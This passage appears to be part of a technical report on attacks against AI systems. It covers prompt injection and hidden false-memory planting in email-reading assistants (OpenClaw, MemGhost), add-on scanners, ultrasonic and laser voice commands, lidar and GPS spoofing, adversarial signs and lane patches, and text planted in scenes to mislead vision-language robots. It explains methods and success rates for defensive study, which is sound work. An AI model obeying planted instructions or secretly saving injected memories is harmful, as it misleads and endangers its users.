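2. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page and passes all its text to the model, including the part a human visitor wouldn't see.
3. The assistant saves the recommendation as a useful fact.
4. The user later asks for travel advice, and the assistant retrieves the note and recommends the fake provider.

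McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer used the same kind of opening to take much fuller control of OpenClaw. They asked it to summarise a web page containing planted text that imitated the markers around the model's own reasoning. OpenClaw then ran a command that added instructions to one of its workspace files. It loads that file into every new session and, by default, carries out the tasks in it every 30 minutes. The new task was to visit the researchers' server and follow any orders it found there, which gave them a way to send new orders that the Gemini calendar attack had lacked.

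In a simpler test, planted text changed OpenClaw's saved memories directly, and the assistant wrote only in capitals in all later sessions. McCauley and colleagues blame a design that lets the model edit the files holding its own instructions. They compare this with a long-standing security rule that a program should not be able to rewrite its instructions while it runs. They showed that these attacks are possible but did not report a success rate.

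### The July 2026 memory experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how often one email could plant a false memory. The attacker knows that the victim has an assistant that reads mail, but doesn't know which model it uses or what its memory already contains. The attacker can send one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of having done so, and later acts on it in a new session. The probability of success is therefore

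P(saved) × P(hidden, if saved) × P(effective, if saved and hidden)

The researchers built a tool called MemGhost to write the emails. They trained a language model against a copy of a typical assistant on their own computers, rewarding emails that got the assistant to save a false memory without mentioning it in its reply. Once trained, MemGhost could write an email for a new false memory in one attempt. One test case planted the claim that the daily limit on the user's payment service had risen to $10,000.

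On 56 new cases, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Sonnet 4.6. Against OpenClaw, 49 emails got through all three stages. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw was working in the background in these tests, as it does when it checks mail on a schedule. Success was generally lower when the user was present and could see the reply.

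Crude requests to secretly save something mostly failed against the strongest models, so the trained attacker made a real difference. An input filter missed over 90% of MemGhost's emails. A model trained to ignore instructions in email still followed them about half the time.

The experiments began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not test spam filters. Zhang later told The Hacker News that the team had sent the emails through ordinary Gmail accounts in a test it had not yet published, and that more than half the cases still ended with a false memory. OpenClaw objected that its guidance tells users to have a separate agent, with no access to memory or files, read untrusted mail and pass on only a summary. Zhang and colleagues did not test that arrangement. It should prevent instructions in an email from changing memory directly, but a false claim could survive in the summary.

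Attacks that plant instructions in an assistant's memory predate OpenClaw. In 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger used web content to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep leaking the user's data in later chats. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI closed the route used to send the data out, but untrusted content could still cause ChatGPT to save memories.

Memory corruption resembles data poisoning because the attacker acts first and the system makes errors later, on requests that look normal. But memory corruption doesn't change the model's parameters. Once the user deletes the false note, the next session starts without it, whereas a developer normally has to retrain a poisoned model. A false note also affects only the assistants that load it, often just one person's, while a poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it. However, an attacker who corrupts memory doesn't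 have to wait for a new round of training.

Deleting the note works only if somebody finds it. OpenClaw keeps its memories in readable text files, but few users check them, and other assistants use databases that are harder to inspect. The assistant may also have written more notes based on the first. Deletion also can't recover a stolen password or a payment already sent.

### Registry scanners

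Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless add-ons. The table shows some of the results. Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 are the language models the scanners used.

| Scanner | Malicious add-ons caught | Harmless add-ons flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
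| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The language models helped most when the harm was in the instructions. On one set of add-ons that mostly expressed attacks in plain language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6. The 7.4% for ClawHub covers only its rules, and the registry also uses other scanners. The rates for the better scanners may be somewhat too high, since researchers wrote most of the malicious test cases. Scanners tended to do worse on add-ons from real registries.

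As with mail attachments, most add-ons are harmless, so a scanner's false alarms can outnumber its correct warnings. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 add-ons, 100 of them malicious, Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 would catch about 95 of the malicious ones but also flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 20 would be correct. On ClawHub, a real registry, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of add-ons, and users who see that many warnings may start to ignore them.

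Harmless and malicious add-ons often need the same access, so scanners can block harmless ones. One scanner blocked a telephone tool for sending a key to the company that had issued it, although the tool normally logs in this way. Scanners also let some attacks through after detecting the malicious behaviour. This accounted for most of the attacks missed by Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, where a language model recorded the behaviour but then classified it as harmless or irrelevant.

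Using several scanners helps because they examine different things, but conflicting results are hard to resolve. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub add-ons. All three flagged the same add-on in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged add-ons had a warning from just one scanner. VirusTotal mostly found malicious code, while SkillSpector mostly found risky instructions and excessive permissions. The registry would lose many useful add-ons if it blocked everything that any scanner flagged, but it would let through most of what the scanners found if it required them to agree.

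### Signing and permission limits

A publisher can sign an add-on with a secret key, which lets the user's software check that nobody has changed it since. If the registry also verifies who owns the key, users can tell a company's official add-on from an imitation. Koc and colleagues report that signing had been proposed for ClawHub but was not yet in use at the end of May 2026.

Signing alone would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers could have signed their own malicious add-ons. Verified identities would have made it harder for one person to keep opening new accounts, but would also have burdened hobbyists. A signature also does not cover material that an add-on fetches later, such as the financial adviser's product list.

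*ClawdPwned* recommends permission manifests, in which each add-on declares the access it needs. If software outside the model enforces the declaration, a weather tool can't read the file of keys. This protects against an add-on that misuses the assistant's access, but not against the main ClawHavoc trick, in which the user pastes a command into the terminal. The command then runs outside the assistant, where the add-on's permissions don't apply. Permission limits would help if the assistant did the installation itself and the limits also stopped it from running arbitrary commands.

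### Reviewing memory

Forcepoint suggests giving each proposed memory a risk score before the assistant saves it, then rejecting the riskiest or asking the user to confirm them. A filter may miss a note such as the false payment limit, which contains no command and could be true. The note's origin is a better sign of risk than its wording, since a claim about the user's bank account from a stranger's email is suspicious however reasonable it sounds.

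Zhang and colleagues recommend that assistants label each memory with its source, ask the user before saving it and log every change. As with other approval requests, it makes sense to keep these rare by asking only when a memory depends on outside content. OpenClaw told The Hacker News that it was considering such controls.

Checking each change on its own may not be enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks on assistants with memory. Some attacks shifted the assistant's behaviour gradually, and others waited for a trigger. Both could pass checks of individual steps until they affected later interactions. If a log recorded the source of each memory, a user who discovered a false one could at least find and delete everything else the assistant saved from the same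 email.

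## False signals sent to microphones, lidar and satellite receivers

False sensor data can mislead a phone or a car even when its model is working properly, just as a false note in memory can mislead an assistant. In signal injection, an attacker makes a sensor record something that isn't there, and the model then interprets the false record correctly. For example, a microphone might record a command that nobody spoke, and the speech recogniser would transcribe it without error. An adversarial input, such as a road sign with stickers on it, instead causes the model to misread an accurate record.

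Hidden voice commands are harder to classify. The attacker distorts a recorded command until people hear only noise but a recogniser still picks out the words. The microphone accurately records a sound that is really in the room, so this is an adversarial input. It is unusual because the recogniser recovers the attacker's original words exactly, and its only "mistake" is detecting words that no person would have made out. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) points out that owners can still hear the distorted sound and become suspicious.

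A malicious phone app can play an ordinary recording of "open the garage door" near a smart speaker. This attack fits neither category, because the microphone records the sound accurately and the assistant transcribes it correctly. The assistant fails by obeying the command without checking whose voice it is.

### Speech carried on ultrasound

People can't hear sound above about 20 kHz, and voice assistants filter it out before recognising speech. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, nevertheless sent commands to assistants using only ultrasound. They used a voice signal m(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

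s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

An ideal microphone would output a copy of s(t), and the filter would remove it. Real microphones and amplifiers also add a small term proportional to the square of the input. Because cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), this term becomes

B · s(t)² = (B/2) · (1 + m(t))² · (1 + cos(4πft))

after the filter: (B/2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

The middle term, B · m(t), is the original voice at audible frequencies. The constant makes no sound, and m(t)² adds some distortion. The filter removes the ultrasound, but only after the circuit has recreated the speech.

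The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices tested, which ran seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. The maximum distances ranged from 2 cm to 175 cm. An Amazon Echo accepted commands from 165 cm away, while an iPhone 6 Plus activated at 2 cm but never recognised the command that followed. Success also depended on background noise. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. In separate experiments that year, *Inaudible Voice Commands* reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Echo at 2 metres.

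An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the volume, because their own loudspeaker also has a squared term, which makes the command audible at high volume. Splitting the signal among many speakers reduces this leakage. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites an array of speakers that achieved a range of 7.6 metres.

A phone set to respond only to its owner's voice is not much harder to attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it.

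*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on voice assistants in newer phones. The attacker hides a small vibrating device under a table, which sends commands as ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command, so the attacker's software adjusts the signal in advance to compensate. The software also imitates the owner's voice, using a recording of about five seconds. Across six phones, including the iPhone 13 and Galaxy S24, the median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command. The attacker needs access to the table beforehand, and the tests didn't include smart speakers.

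The most direct remedy is to filter out ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that this can help, but modifying commercial microphones or fitting external filters has practical difficulties. Software can instead look for traces that the squaring leaves in the recording. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly sorted all 14 of its test recordings. The result is encouraging, but 14 recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate.

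Liu and colleagues had the phone continuously play an ultrasonic signal that makes injected commands unintelligible to the recogniser. The signal blocked more than 98% of three kinds of attack without affecting ordinary speech. It is also an adversarial input, aimed at the attacker's command. However, it plays at 18 kHz, and DolphinAttack had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them.

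### Commands carried by a laser

The kind of microphone used in phones and smart speakers responds to light as well as sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at a device's microphone opening and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone produced the same kind of electrical signal as it would for sound.

Microphones seem to respond to light for two reasons. Light creates a current in the microphone's chip, and it probably also makes the thin membrane beside the chip vibrate. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the chip no longer produced a signal, but light on the membrane still did.

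All 17 devices tested were vulnerable. The table shows some of the results. An attack counted as successful only if the device correctly recognised each of four commands three times in a row. The US limits consumer laser pointers to 5 mW, but some of the "5 mW" pointers the researchers bought were far stronger.

| Device | Minimum power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
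| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

The "at least" figures are the lengths of the test corridors. Beyond a device's range, success dropped quickly. The Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

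In a more realistic test, the researchers stood in a bell tower and sent commands to a Google Home 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window. They needed a telephoto lens, a steady tripod and a clear view of the device. The owner might have noticed the device light up or reply, although an attacker can turn the volume down first. The smart speakers didn't require the owner's voice, even to unlock a door. Phones did, but Google and Apple phones checked the voice only in the wake word. For each of the four phones and tablets they tested, the researchers found a synthetic voice that passed this check.

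These devices date from 2019 or earlier, so the distances may not hold for speakers on sale now. A maker could prevent this version of the attack without changing the speech model. The researchers lit only one of the several microphones on each device, so an assistant could detect the attack by checking whether the other microphones had also picked up the command.

### False echoes in lidar

Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. If an echo returns after a delay Δt, the distance is

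d = c · Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An object 10 metres away produces an echo after about 67 nanoseconds. An attacker who sends a pulse of light to the sensor at that moment can create a point 10 metres away in empty space, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. Many such points together can resemble a car. According to a review of earlier work by Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, attackers can also use injected signals to remove real objects from the lidar's view or distort their shape.

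Some newer lidars vary the time between pulses unpredictably. An attacker's device can still detect each pulse and send back a false echo, but the resulting point cannot appear nearer than the device itself, because the pulse has to reach the device first. To put a point closer to the car, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and send the echo early. An error of 100 nanoseconds puts the point 15 metres from its intended position, and a series of bad guesses produces scattered points instead of the shape of a car.

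*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, lists other limits. Attackers can inject only a limited number of points, and only within a narrow angle. On modern sensors, it remains difficult to create a phantom object less than 5 metres from the car, which is roughly where it would have to be to trigger hard braking directly. The survey suggests it is easier to make a more distant phantom move, since the car's software may track it, predict that it will cross the car's path, and brake. The phantom must stay convincing over many successive scans, which the survey considers achievable with existing techniques.

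### Mirrors, and cars that are moving

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by using a mirror. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed ordinary flat mirrors near a test vehicle with a roof-mounted lidar. A pulse that hits a mirror may bounce to another object and return the same way. The lidar assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it measures

distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

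and records the object behind the mirror. For example, with a mirror 8 metres away and a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar would report a surface 12 metres ahead, where there may be only open road. In one scenario, a mirror at a street corner reflects the pulses onto the side of the car itself, which then seems to be blocked by another object as it turns.

A mirror can also hide an object. If it stands in front of a traffic cone and faces the sky, the lidar pulses never reach the cone and no echo comes back. The mirrors for the experiments cost about $60 in total. Yahia and colleagues tested a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and report that the false points corrupted the vehicle's map of free space and caused emergency braking.

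Randomised pulses give no protection here, because the mirror returns the lidar's own light. A camera near the lidar might not expose the trick either, because it would see the same reflection in roughly the same place, although software that recognised the mirror's edges could treat the area as unreliable. Yahia and colleagues suggest several possible defences, including thermal cameras, but note that all of them have practical limits.

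Speed makes most of these attacks harder. A car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between the scans of a lidar that turns ten times a second. An attacker using a laser has to keep it aimed at the sensor and adjust the false echoes for each new position. A mirror needs no aiming during the attack, but it works only while the car is at the right angle to it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that real-world testing was limited and that a comprehensive evaluation under changing road conditions was still missing. A high success rate against a parked car or a recorded scene is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work in traffic.

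### Two sensors that agree on a phantom

Cars usually combine several sensors, partly so that one can expose another's errors. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the system compares the results, for example by checking whether a camera detection and a lidar detection overlap. In early fusion, the system combines the sensor data first, and a single model looks for objects in the combined data.

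How much fusion helps depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack fools the camera 30% of the time and the lidar 30% of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object only when both sensors report it, a phantom gets through 9% of the time, but the car misses a real object if either sensor is fooled, which happens 51% of the time. If the car accepts any object that either sensor reports, a phantom gets through 51% of the time and a real object is missed 9% of the time. The designer can choose which error to make less likely, but the other becomes more likely. With early fusion, the model learns how to weigh the sensors, so the designer may not know which rule it follows.

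The calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent, but an attacker can try to cause both at once. In April 2026 Khan and Hasan proposed aiming an infrared projector at the road to deceive the camera and injecting signals into the lidar, timed so that both sensors show the same object in the same place. They tested the idea by editing recorded data from KITTI, a public collection of road scenes, without building the equipment. They added 400 phantom cars and pedestrians 20 to 40 metres ahead, each as a picture in the camera image and a matching cluster of points in the lidar data. The detection model reported 342 of them (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

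The figure is less informative about fusion than it seems. Khan and Hasan report no run in which they altered only the lidar data, so it is unclear whether the false picture made any difference, especially since PointPillars, the detector at the core of their system, was designed to find objects in lidar points. The test also assumes that the attacker can produce flawless signals in both sensors at once and can estimate how the two are aligned on the car. The result shows that the model accepts well-made false data, but not that anyone could deliver such data to a moving vehicle. A similar simulation in the survey by Khan and colleagues isn't independent confirmation, because Khan and Hasan worked on both papers.

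### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. An attacker who transmits imitations with slightly different timing can shift the position the receiver reports. Self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, so they normally combine the satellite position with other data, such as lidar scans matched against a detailed map and motion sensor readings of acceleration and rotation. *Drift with Devil* (2020), by Shen, Won and colleagues, is a study of satellite spoofing against positioning systems that combine measurements in this way.

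Systems commonly combine the measurements with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever source is more certain. In one dimension, the filter starts with a position p predicted from the other sensors, receives a satellite position z, and computes

new position = p + K · (z − p), with K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_z²)

where σₚ and σ_z are the uncertainties of the two positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ_z is 0.3 metres and that the other sensors are accurate to 0.1 metres. Then K is 0.1, and a false satellite position one metre to the left moves the estimate by only 10 cm. If the map matching becomes unreliable and σₚ grows to 0.9 metres, K rises to 0.9 and the same false signal moves the estimate by 90 cm, enough to matter in a traffic lane.

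Combining satellite positions with other sensor readings protects a car least when the other sensors are working poorly. The filter that combines the readings can reject a satellite position that jumps far from its prediction, but an attacker can shift the signal gradually. Once the estimate has moved, the next prediction starts from the wrong place, so the filter is less likely to reject the next false position. A car whose estimated position is too far to the right will steer left, even if its cameras and steering work perfectly.

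### How much of the risk comes from the AI?

Signal injection also works against systems that don't use a learned model. Sugawara and colleagues cite one attack that uses light to spoof the sensor that counts drops of medication in infusion pumps, and another that uses ultrasound to disable drones' motion sensors. The Kalman filter is also a fixed formula, not a learned model. In these systems, the weakness is in the sensor and in the software that relies on its readings.

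The voice experiments help separate the risk due to audio hardware from the risk due to the speech model. Siri accepted ultrasonic commands from 175 cm on an iPhone 4s but from only 7.5 cm on an iPhone 5s. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the audio hardware. The speech model has some influence too. Facebook's Portal Mini supports two assistants that use the same microphone, but a laser needed 1 mW to give commands to Alexa and 6 mW to give them to Facebook's own assistant.

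Better training can't help a model detect a false record that looks just like a true one. Khan and Hasan made their phantoms from the data of real cars and pedestrians, so a more accurate detector would probably have reported more of them. A model can help if the injection leaves traces, as the squared term does in a recording, but an attacker may learn to remove them.

AI can make a false signal more harmful. An inaudible sound could once do little more than spoil a recording, but it can now open a garage door because companies have connected microphones to software that understands speech and acts on it without waiting for the owner to confirm. Zhang, Luo and colleagues make a related point about vehicles, where a sensor error does harm only if it persists through sensor fusion and the later stages of the software and changes how the vehicle moves. A designer who can't replace the sensors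 can still add checks later in the software, such as asking for confirmation on the owner's phone before unlocking a door.

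## Misleading the vision of vehicles, drones and robots

A pattern stuck on a road sign misleads the model that interprets the camera's image, but the image itself is accurate, unlike one produced by a false signal. The pattern can do harm only if it keeps misleading the model as the car approaches and the error changes what the car does.

### Designing a pattern for the road

A pattern optimised for one photograph would probably fail as soon as the car moved. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

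minimise over p the average over t of L( f( t(x, p) ), y* )

Here x is a picture of the sign, p is the pattern, and t is a randomly chosen transformation that pastes the pattern onto the sign and then resizes, rotates or darkens the result. f is the model, y* is the output the attacker wants, and L is the loss between the model's output and y*. The attacker's software follows the gradient as in other white-box attacks, but it averages over a batch of transformations in each round and keeps to colours that a printer can reproduce.

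The best-known early example is a 2018 study by Eykholt and others, who used stickers to make a detector miss a stop sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the study's reported success rates as 63.5% on the model the stickers were optimised for and 18.9% on a different one. An average success rate can mask large differences by distance. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack, it hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

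A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers did not have the model's parameters. They altered speed limit signs, designing the changes to be less noticeable to people, and they report that the printed signs consistently fooled the car in real driving.

Other attacks use light, so a person inspecting the sign sees nothing wrong. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 when a round mirror reflected sunlight onto it. Another team made reflective patches that look harmless by day and mislead the model only when a car's headlights strike them at night. A third attack, GhostStripe, uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see. Many cameras record an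 image row by row, so the flicker leaves coloured stripes across the picture. These methods are harder to spot than stickers, but each needs particular conditions, such as direct sun or darkness.

### From one misread frame to a manoeuvre

A self-driving car rarely acts on a single frame. A detection model lists the objects in each frame, and a tracker links these detections over time. A prediction model then estimates where each moving object will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

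Once the tracker has registered a stop sign, it normally keeps the sign for a short time, so if the model then misses it in one frame, nothing changes. If the model misses the sign throughout the approach, the car will not stop for it unless a stored map also shows the sign. Even if the car fails to stop, it crashes only if something is crossing its path. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude from their survey of sensor attacks that misread signs cause harm only in carefully chosen situations, whereas a phantom obstacle directly ahead has a more obvious effect.

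A phantom also has to last over many frames. In one study the survey cites, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

The tracker can also make a small error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues took recorded driving data and changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle, then dropped the original track and its record of the car's past movements. The new track was too short for the prediction model to use, so the system temporarily had no forecast for the car. An attacker would only need to make the system mistake the car's type for long enough, without hiding the car. However, the researchers simulated the labelling error, and the result depends on how a particular tracker works.

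Real systems differ from research prototypes in ways that can affect whether an attack works. Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, does use the prediction model that researchers have attacked, but only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also smooths each object's path first and may make no prediction for something that barely moves. One published attack made a parked car look as if it was about to pull out. According to the survey, Apollo would not have predicted any movement for that car.

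### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether sign attacks work on cars people can buy. They borrowed or rented four vehicles from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

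Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models they were not optimised for. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks and checked that they performed about as well as the originals or better. They generated each pattern using two substitute models and put the altered signs on the empty roof of a car park, where a driver approached each one at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

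The researchers tested three attacks, using two substitutes and five pairings of car and sign type, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. Only two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one research model to another. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its designers had shown it working on one unnamed commercial vehicle.

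Both successful combinations made the same car miss the stop sign all three times, though that car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. One combination used the 2018 attack, which had transferred between research models less than 20% of the time. A commercial system can therefore be easier to fool than a research model, and an attacker who happens to target a vulnerable car may succeed every time.

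Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination, because three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The overall result is more reliable because it rests on 90 runs. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too high because it adds up the sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumes that a single model represents everything a brand sells.

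### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues then investigated why so many attacks had failed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

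For a car with such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach, because the car can store the sign after one clear view. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and the frames are independent. It hides the sign in all of ten frames only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory instead helps an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fools the model in just 10% of frames, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten frames.

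Real frames are not independent, since consecutive images show the same pattern from almost the same place. If all ten frames succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would still work 90% of the time. To allow for this partly, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and treat only the stretches as independent:

sign hidden throughout = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

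fake sign stored at least once = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) … (1 − gₘ)

Here fᵢ is the success rate of the hiding attack in stretch i, and gᵢ is the success rate of the fake sign. The table compares the usual average over frames with the result of the first formula. The researchers measured the frame averages outdoors with printed signs and research models, and calculated the formula's results for speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

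| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, whole approach | Substitute models, average over frames | Substitute models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stop-sign attack | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 attack | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The team behind the 2019 attack had also designed a fake stop sign, which does much better by this measure, with 87.6% in the white-box case and 64.2% through substitutes. Fake signs can be so effective that refinements add little. One refinement nests a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. It raised the average over frames from under 70% to over 80% for a fake sign based on the 2018 method, but the calculated result for the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

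Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the real cars. The only car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that failed to recognize the stop sign under two attacks had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one factor that might matter, and results from four cars can't support a stronger claim.

The low speed on the roof probably also made the sign harder to hide than in traffic. If a sign is visible from 30 metres and the car needs one second to store it in memory, the car gets about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph and about two at 35 mph. Assuming that the attack blocks each chance 90% of the time (an invented figure) and that the chances are independent, it would hide the sign throughout 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph.

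The tests also recorded only whether the car displayed the sign on its dashboard. A missing symbol may have no effect when a human is driving, but a missed sign is a greater risk in a car that brakes or changes speed automatically in response to signs.

### Lane markings that steer the car

Attacks on lane detection affect steering more directly, because a lane-centring system continuously steers towards the middle of the lane it detects. In March 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research group, reported an experiment on a Tesla Model S. Three small stickers on the road made the Autopilot software detect a lane line that wasn't there, and the car steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, since a driver can take over at any time.

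Sato and others later designed a less conspicuous attack. As Gupta and Passerone describe it, the attacker puts a patch on the road, patterned to look like ordinary dirt and wear. The patch shifts the detected lane to the left, and the car follows. The patch is harder to design than an attack on a sign because it has to keep working as it steers the car and changes what the camera sees. Sato and others tested it mainly on recorded driving and in simulation with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They reported that the car left its lane in less than a second on average, which is faster than most drivers react. If that holds on real roads, it weakens Tesla's answer.

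An attacker could also tamper with the model during training. The review by Khan, Islam and Hasan includes an attack that poisons a lane detector's training data so that a few ordinary traffic cones, which would not look suspicious beside a road, trigger a backdoor.

### A drone that comes too close

Some camera drones follow a person automatically. They judge the distance partly from how large the person looks in the image, since

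height in the image = constant × real height / distance

In each video frame, a tracking model draws a box around the person the drone is following, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Irvine, exploited this with a pattern printed on an umbrella. When the person opens the umbrella, the box shrinks and the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

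For example, a drone might normally follow at 10 metres, where the box is 100 pixels high. If the pattern halves the height of the box at every distance, the drone will stop only at 5 metres, where the halved box is again 100 pixels high. The attacker can repeat the effect until the drone crashes or is close enough to catch with a net. The pattern therefore has to keep working as the view changes rapidly, as the road patch does. The researchers tested it on flying drones, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir, so the evidence covers the machine's movement as well as the model's error.

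The person with the umbrella may have good reason to use it, because people also use such drones for stalking. The same weakness matters more to police or border guards whose drones follow suspects.

### How often researchers test a whole vehicle

Most published attacks have much less evidence of this kind. Most of those in the review by Khan, Islam and Hasan relied on recorded data or simulation. Even a physical test may involve only a camera, a printed pattern and a model, with no vehicle responding to the output.

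Wang and colleagues counted six earlier studies showing that stickers or posters could hide or fake a traffic sign in the physical world. Two of the six tested a commercial vehicle, and each of those two used a single model of car and ran every attack only once. The count leaves out *Fooling a Real Car*, which changed how a car read speed limit signs.

According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers had evaluated only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system that combines several sensors. A high success rate in this field usually means that the model often errs, but the commercial tests suggest that the rate for the whole vehicle can be several times lower. The lane and drone attacks are exceptions because the machine reacts directly to the model's output.

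### Written instructions in the scene

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text that the robot's software converts into movement. Such a model can reason about situations its designers never planned for. But because it can also read text in images, it may treat a sign in the scene as an instruction, just as an assistant may follow instructions planted in an email.

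In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) show that a sign's colours can affect whether it misleads a vehicle. They tested DriveLM, a driving system, with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. Signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" had no effect, but when the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, the system decided to drive on.

Their method therefore searches for the words and the appearance together. An attacking language model helps to build a dictionary of candidate texts, and the software tries them in different colours, fonts, sizes and positions. It looks for the text v and appearance a that achieve

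maximum over v and a of the share of images in which f( I with v and a added ) = the attacker's command

The attacker takes the average over many images of the scene because they don't know exactly what the camera will see. This is the same idea as in a printed pattern, except that people can read the result.

Burbano and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 72.8% for a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, 81.8% for driving decisions in DriveLM, and 95.5% for CloudTrack, which searches for a described object from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%. The attack worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. In some tasks it was up to ten times as effective as SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a separate text for each image.

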